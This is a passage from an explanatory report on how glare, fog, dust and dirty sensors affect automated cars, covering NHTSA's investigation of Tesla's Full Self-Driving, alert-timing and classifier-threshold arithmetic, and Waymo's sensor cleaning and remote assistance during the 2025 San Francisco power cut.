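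The table does not prove that missed obstacles are more dangerous than phantoms, because the scene favours that result. All the other cars were on the crossing street, so none could run into the back of the automated car when it braked for nothing. The study also counted a car as having avoided a collision if it waited indefinitely for a safe gap. Nascimento and colleagues chose a junction partly because junctions account for 35% of US crash reports that involve a moving automated or driver-assistance vehicle and allege an injury. Highways account for another 28%, and most of the Tesla complaints come from there. The researchers say their figures apply only to this junction and its deliberately simple control software, and they recommend counting failed crossings in future.

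### Faults in recorded data

The toolkit that Possenti and colleagues released in 2026 starts with the sensor instead. It has 94 routines, of which 41 are for camera images, 27 for lidar and 26 for radar. An engineer chooses a fault and its severity, and the program applies the fault to a series of consecutive recorded frames, called a burst. It labels every frame with the type of fault, its severity and the part of the sensor affected. Running it again with the same settings produces the same damage.

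These labels make the toolkit well suited to testing how software detects sensor degradation. If a routine puts dirt on the camera from frame 200 to frame 300, an engineer can see how many frames pass before the vehicle's software detects it, and whether the software also reports dirt on clean frames. The toolkit also covers other causes of phantom obstacles, such as reflected radar waves and interference from other vehicles' lidars.

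Possenti and colleagues applied their routines to the Boreas driving recordings and published examples of the altered images, point clouds and radar scans. Readers can judge by eye whether the simulated mud resembles real mud, but the examples do not show whether a detector would report a phantom obstacle in it.

Even with a detector added, a recording could not show whether the car would crash, because the recorded car has already driven its route. If the software decides to brake at frame 250, the next frame still shows the view from a car that didn't brake, and the traffic behind never reacts. Other tools, including several that Possenti and colleagues list, inject faults in a simulator, where the car does respond. CarFASE, for example, has altered the brightness of the camera images that reach OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance program.

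An experiment could combine the two approaches to study phantom braking caused by dirty sensors. Researchers would run a real detector on the toolkit's soiled recordings and note where each phantom appears and how long it lasts. They would then inject phantoms with the same positions and durations into a simulated motorway, with a car following close behind.

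## Tesla's Full Self-Driving in glare, fog and dust

On 2 July 2026, three days after closing its case on Teslas that braked with nothing in their way, NHTSA wrote to the company about crashes in poor visibility. The letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), concerns Full Self-Driving (FSD). Despite its name, FSD is a driver-assistance system that a driver must supervise on both motorways and city streets. NHTSA is investigating nine crashes that happened while FSD was in use in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust.

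Glare, fog and dust can't be wiped off a lens like mud, and they obscure the driver's view as well as the cameras'. NHTSA limits the investigation to conditions that the car "cannot clear", which leaves out ordinary rain and darkness, since wipers and headlights can deal with those. A driver usually knows that the sun is low or the road is foggy, but can't tell how much of the road the software can no longer detect.

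### The switch to cameras alone

Teslas used to combine cameras with a forward radar. In May 2021 the company announced that it would drop the radar from the Model 3 and Model Y, according to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the electric-car site Electrek. Tesla called the camera-only approach Tesla Vision. During the switch, it developed a degradation detection system and sent it to new and existing cars as a software update.

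The two changes are related. When the sun blinds a camera, radar can still measure the distance to some of the objects ahead. Without radar, the software has to determine from the images alone whether they are good enough to drive by. A Tesla has several cameras, but the forward-facing ones are exposed to the same sun or fog, so comparing their images is a weak check.

### A fatal crash on Interstate 17

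The crash that led to the investigation happened near Rimrock, Arizona, about 100 miles north of Phoenix. State police said it occurred just after 5 p.m. on 27 November 2023, according to an Associated Press report carried by KQED. Two vehicles had collided on the freeway and blocked the left lane. Johna Story, 71, got out of her own vehicle to help direct traffic around them, and a Model Y running FSD struck and killed her. Electrek's *Tesla settles lawsuit over fatal ‘Full Self-Driving’ pedestrian crash* calls hers the first known pedestrian death tied to the system.

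Bloomberg later published video of the crash. It shows the car heading fast into a low sun and veering left as a man waves at it, in the description given by Futurism. (NHTSA dates the crash to 28 November. Five in the afternoon in Arizona is midnight in Universal Time, so a log kept in that time would show the next day.)

Glare had also impaired drivers' vision in the earlier collision, so a person driving without FSD might have hit somebody on that stretch of road too. But a dazzled driver knows they can't see well and can slow down before anything appears. The federal investigation centers on whether the Model Y's software similarly detected that its visibility was reduced.

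Tesla reported the crash to NHTSA on 27 June 2024, seven months after it happened. The next day it began developing an update to the degradation detection system. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) gives these dates but not Tesla's reason for the update.

Story's family sued Tesla, and the company settled on secret terms. Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving* (2026) reported the settlement the day before NHTSA sent its letter. A trial could have made the car's data public.

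### From four crashes to nine

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, an early stage of a defect investigation, on 17 October 2024. It had found four crashes in the reports that carmakers must file under its Standing General Order on crashes involving automation. On 18 March 2026 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which Electrek (2026) describes as the last step before the agency either closes a case or pushes for a recall. The table compares the documents that opened the two stages, both titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2024; NHTSA, 2026).

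| | October 2024 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Case number | PE24031 | EA26002 |
| Estimated vehicles | 2,410,002 | 3,203,754 |
| Crashes | 4 | 9 |
| Deaths | 1 | 1 |
| Injuries | 1 | 1 |
| Alleged defect | FSD's controls fail to react appropriately to reduced visibility | FSD's degradation detection fails to recognise reduced visibility and warn the driver |

The five added crashes involved no further reported deaths or injuries. The change in NHTSA's question, shown in the last row, matters more. In 2024 the agency was asking whether FSD could cope with poor visibility. By 2026 it was asking whether FSD could detect when it was not coping and warn the driver in time, which even a system that performs badly in poor visibility could do.

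On the evidence so far, NHTSA is concerned that FSD does not detect impaired camera visibility and warn the driver in time. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's own answers revealed more crashes of the same kind, and in each of them FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead in its path or had never detected it.

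NHTSA doesn't say how many of the nine crashes had no alert and how many had a late one, or how late the alerts came. Dividing the nine crashes by 3.2 million cars wouldn't give a useful crash rate, because an owner may use FSD every day or may have tried it once. A useful rate would require the distance driven with FSD in glare, fog and dust, and ideally there would be a comparable rate for people driving unaided. NHTSA has asked Tesla for monthly mileage in each driving mode since July 2024, which would help but wouldn't separate foggy miles from clear ones.

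The count of nine may be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying all crashes with FSD engaged, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting over part of the period. NHTSA is also examining six more recent incidents, not included in the nine, that may be related.

Tesla analysed the nine crashes and concluded that the updated detection system might have affected three of them if the cars had had it. "Affected" is vague, since an earlier warning might have prevented a crash, made it less severe or changed nothing. Tesla did not identify even a possible effect on the other six. Three in nine is not an estimate of how well the update works in general, because the sample includes only crashes. It excludes drives on which the old system warned in time or the driver took over without a warning.

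In March 2026 NHTSA did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it, but its concern covered both the original and updated versions.

### How the seconds run out

In the July letter, NHTSA breaks the warning process into steps and asks Tesla how long each one takes. For every visibility condition that makes FSD hand control back to the driver, it wants four intervals:

- from the moment an obscuration comes into view until the system recognises it;
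- from recognition until the system decides to stay engaged or disengage;
- from recognition until it alerts the driver;
- from the alert until it disengages.

The agency also wants to know whether the car brakes, slows or steers at or before disengagement, and which conditions never start the process because the system can't recognise them.

No values are public, so this example uses invented ones. A car is travelling at 108 kilometres an hour, or 30 metres a second, when it enters glare. The system takes two seconds to recognise the problem and another half a second to alert the driver. The driver takes two and a half seconds to look up, understand and press the brake, and the car then decelerates at 7 metres per second squared.

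| Step | Time | Distance covered | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glare begins, system recognises it | 2.0 s | 60 m | 60 m |
| System alerts the driver | 0.5 s | 15 m | 75 m |
| Driver reacts | 2.5 s | 75 m | 150 m |
| Car brakes to a stop | 4.3 s | 64 m | 214 m |

The driver can stop in time if a stopped car is more than 214 metres beyond the point where the glare begins. Braking takes up less than a third of that distance. The Tesla travels the other 150 metres at full speed while first the software and then the driver detect the problem.

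The same figures show what an alert "immediately before the crash" is worth. An alert that comes *T* seconds before the car would reach the obstacle leaves the driver a distance *vT*, and the reaction time *t* uses up *vt* of it. The speed at impact is then

$$v_{\text{impact}}=\sqrt{v^2-2a\,v\,(T-t)}$$

for any *T* longer than *t*, until the expression under the root reaches zero and the car stops short. If *T* is shorter than *t*, the car hits the obstacle at full speed.

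| Alert before reaching the obstacle | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 108 km/h |
| 2 seconds | 108 km/h |
| 3 seconds | 95 km/h |
| 4 seconds | 59 km/h |
| 4.5 seconds | 28 km/h |
| 5 seconds | Stops in time |

With these assumptions, a warning less than two and a half seconds before impact comes too late for the driver to brake, while a warning two seconds earlier than that lets the driver shed most of the car's speed. A driver who is already watching the road and reacts in one and a half seconds has one more second to brake in every row. Swerving can also take less distance than stopping, if the next lane is free.

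Disengaging too soon after the alert can make things worse. Suppose FSD disengages one second after the alert sounds. The driver in the example needs another second and a half to take over, and the car travels as much as 45 metres in that time with nobody steering. If FSD stays engaged instead, it keeps steering even though the alert has just indicated that it is unreliable. A sensible compromise is for FSD to keep steering and start slowing the car at once, which is presumably why the agency asks about braking and deceleration as well as alerts.

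Slowing matters most in fog, where even a perfect warning may come too late. A driver who can see only 50 metres and needs two and a half seconds to react can stop within that distance only at speeds up to about 51 kilometres an hour. At 108 kilometres an hour, the car can't stop within 50 metres even if the driver brakes instantly.

NHTSA starts the first interval when an obscuration comes into view, which may be well before it degrades the images. For example, a wall of dust across a desert road may be visible from 300 metres away, so a car travelling at 30 metres a second would take ten seconds to reach it. The software can use that time only if it predicts that the dust will block its view. If it only checks whether its current images are usable, it will detect no problem until the car is inside the dust.

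A count of crashes "with FSD engaged" would miss any in which FSD disengaged a second before impact. NHTSA therefore counts any crash in which the system was on at some point in the 15 seconds before impact, or the last 450 metres at the speed in the example. NHTSA's first letter, *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024), used a 30-second window.

### The "Vision Failsafe" classifiers

NHTSA's July letter names two pieces of software that appear to decide whether a camera image is too poor to drive by, the "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and a "Vision Failsafe Ranker". NHTSA doesn't explain how they work, but it asks about them as if they were classifiers trained on example images. It requests the sizes of their training, validation and test sets, how many of those images show fog, glare or airborne dust, and where Tesla set the cutoff that triggers the failsafe. It also requests ten randomly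 chosen examples of every condition that triggers it.

For each classifier, NHTSA requests four counts: degraded views caught, degraded views missed, clear views passed, and clear views flagged. A single accuracy figure would be nearly useless because poor visibility is rare. The following comparison of three invented classifiers assumes that visibility is degraded for 100 of 100,000 minutes of driving.

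| | Never warns | Low cutoff | High cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degraded minutes caught | 0 | 95 | 60 |
| Degraded minutes missed | 100 | 5 | 40 |
| False alerts | 0 | 999 | 50 |
| Share of alerts that are right | – | 9% | 55% |
| Accuracy | 99.90% | 99.00% | 99.91% |

The classifier with the high cutoff has the best accuracy, but it misses 40% of the dangerous minutes. Lowering the cutoff catches nearly all of them and makes the classifier less accurate than one that never issues an alert. Drivers would probably also prefer the high cutoff, since ten out of eleven alerts from the low one are false.

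The number of fog, glare and dust images matters for a similar reason. If only 20 of a million test images showed dust, the test would provide almost no evidence of how well the system performs in dust.

### From red to yellow

Drivers who receive many needless alerts learn to ignore them. A carmaker can respond by raising the cutoff for alerts or by making them less intrusive. In 2024 Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" message on the car's screen from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA has asked Tesla why it made the change and requested any studies of how the change affected safety and drivers' ability to notice that they needed to intervene.

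Tesla has not publicly explained the change, but there is a reasonable case for it. A red warning with a sound should mean "take over now". If the message often appeared when the system's confidence was only reduced, using the strongest signal for it would have made that signal less effective in real emergencies.

A driver notices a silent message only by looking at the screen. In a Model 3 or Model Y, the screen is in the middle of the dashboard, and a driver following Tesla's instructions is looking at the road. A chime alerts that driver, as well as one looking at a phone. If the missing sound delays the driver's reaction by one second, an alert five seconds ahead of the obstacle works like an alert four seconds ahead. In the example above, the car then hits the obstacle at 59 kilometres an hour instead of stopping.

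The public documents don't show when in 2024 Tesla made the change or which of the nine cars had it. The fatal crash happened before the change, so the softer alert can't have contributed to it.

### Less false braking, and what it may cost

NHTSA also asks about every update since 1 April 2023 that was meant to reduce false detections, and the braking they cause, in poor visibility. Haze and low sun produce shapes and contrasts that can be mistaken for objects. A real car in haze can look just as faint as a false one, so any change that makes the software ignore faint shapes risks making it ignore a real car.

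The agency therefore asks how Tesla made each improvement, giving threshold tuning, larger datasets and better labelling as examples. The method matters because better data can reduce false alarms without the extra missed obstacles that come with a higher threshold. NHTSA also asks about any trade-offs Tesla observed, such as a rise in missed objects.

No public evidence shows that such a change contributed to any of the nine crashes. The agency still has good reason to ask, because it was also pressing Tesla about unnecessary braking during the same years. Tesla could address the problem in either inquiry with a change that made the other problem worse.

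### When sensors disagree

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has long defended the removal of radar by arguing that conflicting sensor readings are more dangerous than relying on one good sensor. If the radar detects an obstacle and the camera doesn't, the software has to choose between them. *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026), a Chinese article labelled as AI-generated, summarises this position and adds that Tesla tried its own high-precision radar in some Model S and Model X cars before giving it up.

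The argument has some merit, since a simple rule for combining two sensors adds either false alarms or missed obstacles. Older automotive radars are also poor at telling a stopped car from a bridge or a sign, so designers have often made the software ignore stationary returns to avoid constant false braking. Such a radar might have discarded the obstacles that matter most here, a halted vehicle and a person standing on the road. Nobody has shown that the old Tesla radar would have saved Johna Story, and even a clean radar failed to track a parked car in one of the test runs by Stowe and colleagues.

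This argument is weaker as a general case against a second sensor. The software can rely more on the camera in clear weather and more on the radar in fog, provided that it can detect which conditions it is in. Disagreement between the sensors helps it do so. If the radar keeps tracking a vehicle after the camera has lost it, that is strong evidence that something is wrong with the camera's view. A car with only cameras has no such conflict to resolve, so it lacks this evidence.

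Tesla's record doesn't clearly support the argument either. If radar had been a major source of confusion, needless braking should have fallen after Tesla removed the sensor, but some of the data in NHTSA's braking investigation suggested that such braking had increased.

Musk seems to have held a more qualified view in private. According to 快科技, citing Electrek, he wrote that high-resolution radar combined with vision would be better than vision alone, but that no satisfactory radar was available. The same account says Tesla engineers warned that rain and sunlight could blind the cameras, and that Musk overruled them. Both claims are third-hand. If the private message is accurate, the disagreement was partly about the radars on sale in 2021, and better ones have appeared since.

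An internal Tesla paper called "Radar Saves Us" might settle some of this. Tesla gave it to NHTSA during the preliminary evaluation, and NHTSA writes that it "appears particularly relevant" to changes in the degradation detection system and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of vision-only sensing. The agency now wants the emails, meeting notes, test records and data behind it. The paper is not public. Its title suggests that radar was useful, but the paper may be an engineer's proposal that colleagues rejected for good reasons, or a list of cases in which radar helped, with no comparison to cases in which it did harm.

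### Counting photons

Tesla addresses glare with software. On an earnings call in April 2025, the company said it had developed a "direct photon-counting" capability that, in NHTSA's account, eliminates camera degradation in glare. The name suggests that the driving software works from each pixel's raw signal instead of the processed image.

Using raw photon counts instead of a processed picture could help a good deal in glare. Suppose that in ordinary light a pixel collects 1,000 photons from the road and 900 from a dark car on it. Low sun scattering in the windscreen adds 99,000 photons to both, so the difference is still 100, but out of 100,000. A simple picture format that divides that range into 256 even steps has steps of about 390 photons, so the car and the road will often come out as the same shade, even though the raw counts still contain the difference.

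Photon counts also contain noise. Photons arrive at random, so a count of *N* typically varies by about √*N*. Without the glare, the variation is about 32 photons, so a difference of 100 stands out. With the glare, the variation is about 316, which hides the difference. Averaging over 100 pixels brings the variation back down to about 32, which works for a nearby car but not for a distant one that covers only a few pixels. Glare can also saturate a pixel. If the pixel's limit is 50,000 photons, it gives that same reading for both the road and the car, and no software can separate them.

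It is therefore plausible that using raw counts reduces the problem, but hard to accept that it eliminates it. The claim is also about glare, not fog. In fog that limits a person's sight to about 100 metres, a car at that distance has roughly 2% of its normal contrast, because the fog scatters away most of the light coming from the car and scatters other light towards the viewer. Raw counts can preserve the remaining contrast but can't restore what the fog has removed.

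NHTSA asks Tesla for tests of the capability in reduced visibility, for its view on whether the capability would have improved detection in each crash, and for a list of the hardware versions that can run it. Older hardware that can't run it could be a serious limit, since the investigation covers models from as far back as 2016. However, Transport Topics' *Tesla settles lawsuit tied to fatal 2023 FSD crash in Arizona* reports that Tesla says it has changed the cameras on older vehicles.

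In the letter, NHTSA also asks whether Tesla changed the failsafe's cutoffs because of photon counting. If engineers believe the cameras can now cope with glare, they could logically let the system tolerate more of it before giving a warning. If they overestimate the improvement, the car will warn later even though its cameras see only slightly better.

### The driver's duty, and what Tesla tells drivers

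Tesla's simplest defence is that FSD is a supervised system. It told NHTSA in April 2024 that its owner's manual, on-screen messages and an instructional video make clear that the car is not autonomous, that the driver must stay vigilant, and that the driver remains in full control. On this view, a driver heading into blinding sun should take over without waiting for a message, because people are good at noticing when they are dazzled and the classifier is only a backup.

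The defence is sound to a point and fits the definition of driver assistance, but it depends on drivers believing it. In May 2024 a NHTSA official wrote to Tesla, in an email attached to NHTSA's first letter, that its social media posts conflicted with its instructions. Tesla had, for example, promoted the story of a man who used FSD to get to hospital during a heart attack. The official thought such posts might encourage people to see FSD as a chauffeur.

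By July 2026 NHTSA had collected 15 examples of public messages from Tesla and Musk, and was asking whether each was accurate and whether it implied more automation than the system has. Several concern visibility. Tesla wrote that "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions", above a video in which the driver appears to be filming the road. When someone posted that FSD struggles in fog, rain and direct sunlight, Musk replied that it "can operate in all conditions". Other examples concern driver attention, such as Musk answering yes, depending on the surrounding traffic, when asked whether a driver could text while using FSD.

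A driver who believes these messages has no reason to take over in fog. The agency says the circumstances of the nine crashes indicate that drivers may not have known that the conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for intervening. This is uncertain because nobody has published interviews with the drivers, and some of them could have known and looked away anyway.

How much the warning system matters depends on how attentive Tesla's drivers are. An alert about glare adds little for a driver who watches the road constantly, but it may be the only thing that regains the attention of one whose mind has drifted after an hour of faultless driving. NHTSA asks Tesla for its research on reaction times and a list of the activities the company considers acceptable while FSD is driving.

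Nobody in a robotaxi has a duty to supervise the driving. Tesla is developing its robotaxi service from FSD, and in May 2025 NHTSA asked how those cars would handle glare, fog, dust, rain and snow. The agency's *Information Request ID PE24031-02* (2025) distinguishes rides that begin in such conditions from rides that run into them on the way. Tesla can refuse to start a ride in fog, but a car that runs into fog during a ride has to detect it and get to safety without a driver to alert.

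### After the September deadline

Tesla's answers to the July letter were originally due on 12 August 2026. A week earlier, the company asked for more time on eight of the 24 requests, and NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline for those eight to 23 September. They include the requests about "Radar Saves Us", photon counting, the individual crashes and false braking. The answers about the warning intervals, the yellow alert and the failsafe classifiers were still due in August.

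NHTSA does not appear to have announced a recall, the closure of its investigation or any new finding since then. On 5 December 2026, 试驾备忘录 still described the investigation as under way and said that version 15 of FSD, released in November, changes how the car chooses its speed in bad weather. If that is right, Tesla has started to work on the part of the problem that warnings can't solve.

The public may never see most of what Tesla sent. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), sent with its first answers, Tesla asked the agency to keep the marked material secret "in perpetuity", arguing that competitors could use it. It asked for the same protection for its data on 22 reported incidents in December 2025 and on eight more in March 2026. In a separate case brought by the publisher of *The Washington Post*, a federal judge ruled that Tesla's crash narratives and its hardware and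 software versions are exempt from disclosure. According to Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026), the judge was not persuaded that releasing data on the cars' operational design domain would do comparable harm.

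## Waymo's sensor cleaning and remote assistance

Waymo's robotaxis operate at level 4, with nobody in the driver's seat to take over when dirt or fog obscures the sensors. The car has to keep its sensors clean and detect when cleaning isn't enough. It can then slow down, pull over or send a question to a remote worker. Waymo, a sister company of Google, had more than 3,000 cars in six US cities in February 2026. By September it was serving the public in 14 cities, according to Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*.

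### Thirteen cameras, four lidars, six radars

Those are the sensor counts for the sixth-generation system, which Waymo began running without a human driver in February 2026. According to Waymo, the sensors' views overlap all around the car and reach up to 500 metres. The new cameras have 17 megapixels each, and the car needs fewer than half as many as the previous generation did. Waymo doesn't discuss a drawback of having fewer cameras: if they divide the view about evenly, a splash that blinds one now removes at least twice as large a share of the camera coverage as before.

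Waymo relies on the other sensors to fill such a gap. Short-range lidars cover the same areas close to the car as the cameras do, and Waymo says lidar and radar let the car keep perceiving its surroundings when a camera's view is limited. The argument for using several sensor types, rather than only cameras as Tesla does, is that they fail in different conditions. For example, low sun blinds cameras and spray interferes with lidar, but neither affects radar much.

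The overlap between sensors works well for solid objects but not for lights, because only the cameras record colour. Lidar can show that a traffic signal hangs over a junction but not whether it is red, green or dark, and it can detect a bus but not the bus's flashing red lights. If mud covers the camera that faces the signal, the car's four lidars and six radars can't supply the missing information.

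Waymo also builds extra range into each sensor so that it can lose some and still see far enough. A lidar that reaches 300 metres when clean still reaches 150 behind a film that passes half the light. If the car needs only 150 metres at its current speed, it can drive on until the next cleaning. (These distances are invented, since Waymo doesn't publish the real margins.)

### Keeping the sensors clean

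Waymo describes four ways of keeping fog droplets, rain, dust and grime off the sensors of its fifth-generation cars. Water-repellent films make drops bead and run off, the housings shape the natural flow of air around the sensors, an air puffer blows pulses of air at the surfaces, and wipers clean them. *Creating an all-weather Driver*, a Waymo post from October 2025, also describes heating elements, which matter most for ice. Waymo can also fit different cleaning equipment to cars in colder cities.

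A puff of air won't remove dried mud, and a dry wiper tends to smear it. Washer fluid is the usual remedy, but neither post mentions any.

Waymo states that the system keeps the sensors clear enough for a car to continue carrying passengers without pulling over. It has not published how long a cleaning cycle takes, how often one fails, or how much dirt can build up before a car slows down, and no outside group appears to have measured any of this. Counting lidar points on a target car, as Stowe and colleagues did, before and after one cleaning cycle would be a simple way to measure how much of the view the cleaning restores.

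### How a car can tell fog from a dirty window

Cleaning can remove dirt from a car's sensors but can't clear fog, so a car that has lost part of its view should respond differently to each. Waymo's cars estimate the weather from data they already collect for driving. Waymo's *What's in the forecast* explains that the cars classify conditions using the presence or absence of raindrops on their sensor windows. They also use their sensors much as researchers use laser instruments to measure clouds and dust storms. Waymo's engineers compared the cars' data with readings from dedicated visibility sensors and derived a measure of how far one can see.

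Meteorologists call this number the meteorological optical range, the distance over which the air removes 95% of the light in a beam. Waymo gives a range of 500 metres as an example of very foggy air, while at 1,300 metres the air doesn't look foggy.

The company hasn't published its method, but the physics allows a simple one. Suppose a lidar measures the echo from a wall at distance *r* whose clear-air echo it knows from earlier drives. As described earlier, fog multiplies the echo by exp(−2*σr*) and a dirty window multiplies it by *τ*². With one wall, the car can't separate the two effects. With two walls at different distances, it can divide one result by the other, and the window cancels out:

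$$\frac{q_2}{q_1}=e^{-2\sigma(r_2-r_1)},\qquad V=\frac{3}{\sigma}$$

Here *q*₁ and *q*₂ are the measured echoes as fractions of their clear-air strength, and *V* is the optical range. The table compares fog with an optical range of 500 metres and a window that lets through 74% of the light.

| | Echo from a wall at 50 m | Echo from a wall at 100 m | Second divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog only | 55% | 30% | 0.55 |
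| Dirty window only | 55% | 55% | 1.00 |
| Both | 30% | 17% | 0.55 |

Fog and dirt on the sensor both reduce the first wall's echo to 55% of its normal strength. Comparing it with the echo from the second, more distant wall distinguishes the two causes, because fog weakens the distant echo more, while dirt weakens both equally.

Comparing readings from different cars could provide another check. Waymo combines readings from its whole fleet into a map that tracks San Francisco's fog as it comes in from the Pacific and burns off. The map also shows drizzle that the local weather radar misses. If one car detects thick fog on a street where ten others detect none, its window is probably dirty. Waymo doesn't say whether it uses the map for this, but it does use it to decide where and when to operate.

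In fog, the software keeps the car farther behind the vehicle in front. On winter roads, it distinguishes between snow, slush, ice and ordinary road surface. When the tyres have less grip, it slows the car and brakes more gently. Waymo has not said at what visibility a car slows, pulls over or refuses a trip.

### Storms and winter in 2026

In October 2025, Waymo said its cars already handled rain, fog, sandstorms and freezing temperatures, and that it was extending them to snowier weather. By then it had driven tens of thousands of miles in snow, equivalent to less than 0.1% of its more than 100 million driverless miles. It doesn't say how many of the snow miles had a person behind the wheel.

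Denver will provide better evidence. In *Waymo cars will land in Denver "soon"*, Chuang (2026) describes riding in a sixth-generation car there in August, when dozens of them had been carrying Waymo employees for more than a month. The public service opened in September, so its first winter had barely begun by early December. In *Driverless cars hit the streets of downtown Detroit*, Kast and Grainer (2026) report that Waymo started tests there in October with no one at the wheel. WJR's *Can Robotaxis Handle Michigan Winters?* (2026) leaves open how well Waymo's mix of sensors and Tesla's cameras will handle the coming winter there.

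Several Waymo cars held up traffic in San Francisco on 18 November because they couldn't get through streets flooded by rain, according to *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026). CBS News reported the same day that the company had since suspended its service across the Bay Area (*Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*, 2026). The cars could have got stuck even with clean sensors, because cameras, lidars and radars detect the surface of a flood but don't measure how deep the water is.

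Five days later, Waymo paused the Bay Area service again, this time before the bad weather arrived. ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) attributes the pause to the forecast of a stormy Thanksgiving week. Stopping the fleet in advance is the safest limit on where and when the cars drive, because no car has to recognise the hazard on its own. It also means the cars were not yet ready for that weather. The public record of 2026 appears to contain no comparable failure in dense fog or dust storms, and no independent measurement of success in those conditions.

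### What the remote agent sees and decides

When a Waymo car's software cannot confidently interpret a scene, it can send a request to remote assistance. Waymo was one of seven companies that answered questions from Senator Edward Markey, and its letter of 17 February 2026 describes the process. Agents do not watch the cars as they drive. Each request goes to an available agent with the right certification, who returns to a common pool after answering. Requests range from checking whether a car is clean or occupied to suggesting a path around an obstacle.

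The car and the remote agent communicate mainly through questions and answers. Waymo (2024) describes the tools the agent can use, for example when the cones at a construction site stand in an unusual pattern. The agent can view live images from the car's exterior cameras and a 3D representation of what the car perceives, and can rewind the recordings.

When a camera is muddy, the drawing helps because it also uses lidar and radar data. But it shows the software's estimate, so a phantom obstacle appears in it as an object. Rewinding may be the best of the three tools for a muddy camera, since the recording can show the same stretch of road before the mud hit.

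The car's software controls the steering, brakes and accelerator throughout. It can reject a suggestion, and in one of Waymo's videos it waits to follow a suggested path because a cyclist is about to enter it. The one exception is a tool that lets a specially trained agent prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 miles an hour. As of February 2026, Waymo had never used it outside training. Tesla gives its remote staff more power, and said in its reply to Markey that they may, as a last resort, drive a car directly at up to 10 miles an hour.

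### Seventy agents

About 70 agents are on duty at any time, or roughly one for every 43 cars. Half are in the United States and half are in the Philippines. Waymo confirms in *Advice not control* (2026) that the 70 include its Event Response Team, a US group that handles collisions and emergency services.

A signal typically takes 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a car and an American centre, or 250 milliseconds if the centre is abroad. At 30 miles an hour, a car travels about 7 metres in the half-second needed to send a picture to a centre in the Philippines and receive an answer. The agent's thinking time adds much more delay. Waymo says the whole exchange takes "a matter of seconds" on average. The software therefore has to check every answer against a scene that has since changed, and the company does not use agents to avoid collisions.

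Waymo told Markey that the cars resolve the vast majority of their requests themselves before an agent answers. It declined to give the number of requests per mile, the ratio of agents to cars, or a list of crashes and near misses in which remote advice played a part, calling this information trade secrets. The average response time can also hide rare but long delays. A system that answered in five seconds on 364 days of the year and in ten minutes on the remaining day would still have a low average.

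### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many of its traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but during the outage the software sometimes asked an agent to confirm that it was safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks out of caution when it had fewer cars.

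On 30 January, Waymo (2026) gave California's Public Utilities Commission a timeline of the incident. The first traffic signals failed around noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for some hours. At about 5 p.m., requests for remote assistance began to rise far above their usual number, and answers slowed. Cars stood still at junctions while they waited for an answer. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

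Such a system can go from working well to failing badly with a small rise in demand. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 800 cars share a group of agents who can answer 40 requests a minute, and that each car, while moving, asks for help once every *T* minutes. If the requests exceed 40 a minute, cars accumulate in the queue until so few are still moving that they generate only 40. The number waiting is then

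$$W=800-40\,T$$

and each one waits *W*/40 minutes.

| Each moving car asks once every | Requests if all 800 are moving | Cars stuck waiting | Wait for an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 minutes | 32 a minute | Few | Short |
| 20 minutes | 40 a minute | At the limit | Growing |
| 15 minutes | 53 a minute | 200 | 5 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 80 a minute | 400 | 10 minutes |

An increase of a third above the limit leaves a quarter of the fleet stopped in the road. The real effect may be worse, because a stationary robotaxi can block the ones behind it. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, noted that pictures from that evening showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, and that it may be hard to untangle them by treating each car as independent.

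The published figures don't fully explain the backlog. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if every crossing had required an answer, and half of them had happened in the 55 minutes before the suspension, agents would have received about 64 requests a minute, which 70 agents could have handled at a minute each. Perhaps only some agents were certified to answer these requests, or they were busy with requests from the rest of the country, or cars stuck in traffic asked repeatedly. Darkness may also have contributed. The sun set just before 5 p.m., and an unlit signal on an unlit street is hard for a camera to see. Waymo hasn't said whether this was a factor.

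Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer that the state's rules class as needing outside help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Waymo notes that the count includes stops for ordinary congestion. Some accounts of the evening, including SFCTA (2026) and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), refer to 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that is the number of stops, not cars.

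SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) presents the city's own records, which list 42 separate reported incidents involving automated vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Most reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after the service was suspended, because the suspension didn't move cars that were already stuck. A stationary Waymo car blocked an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Another blocked a fire unit on its way to a working fire. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. The city believes its figures are too low because its staff had more urgent work than recording robotaxi incidents.

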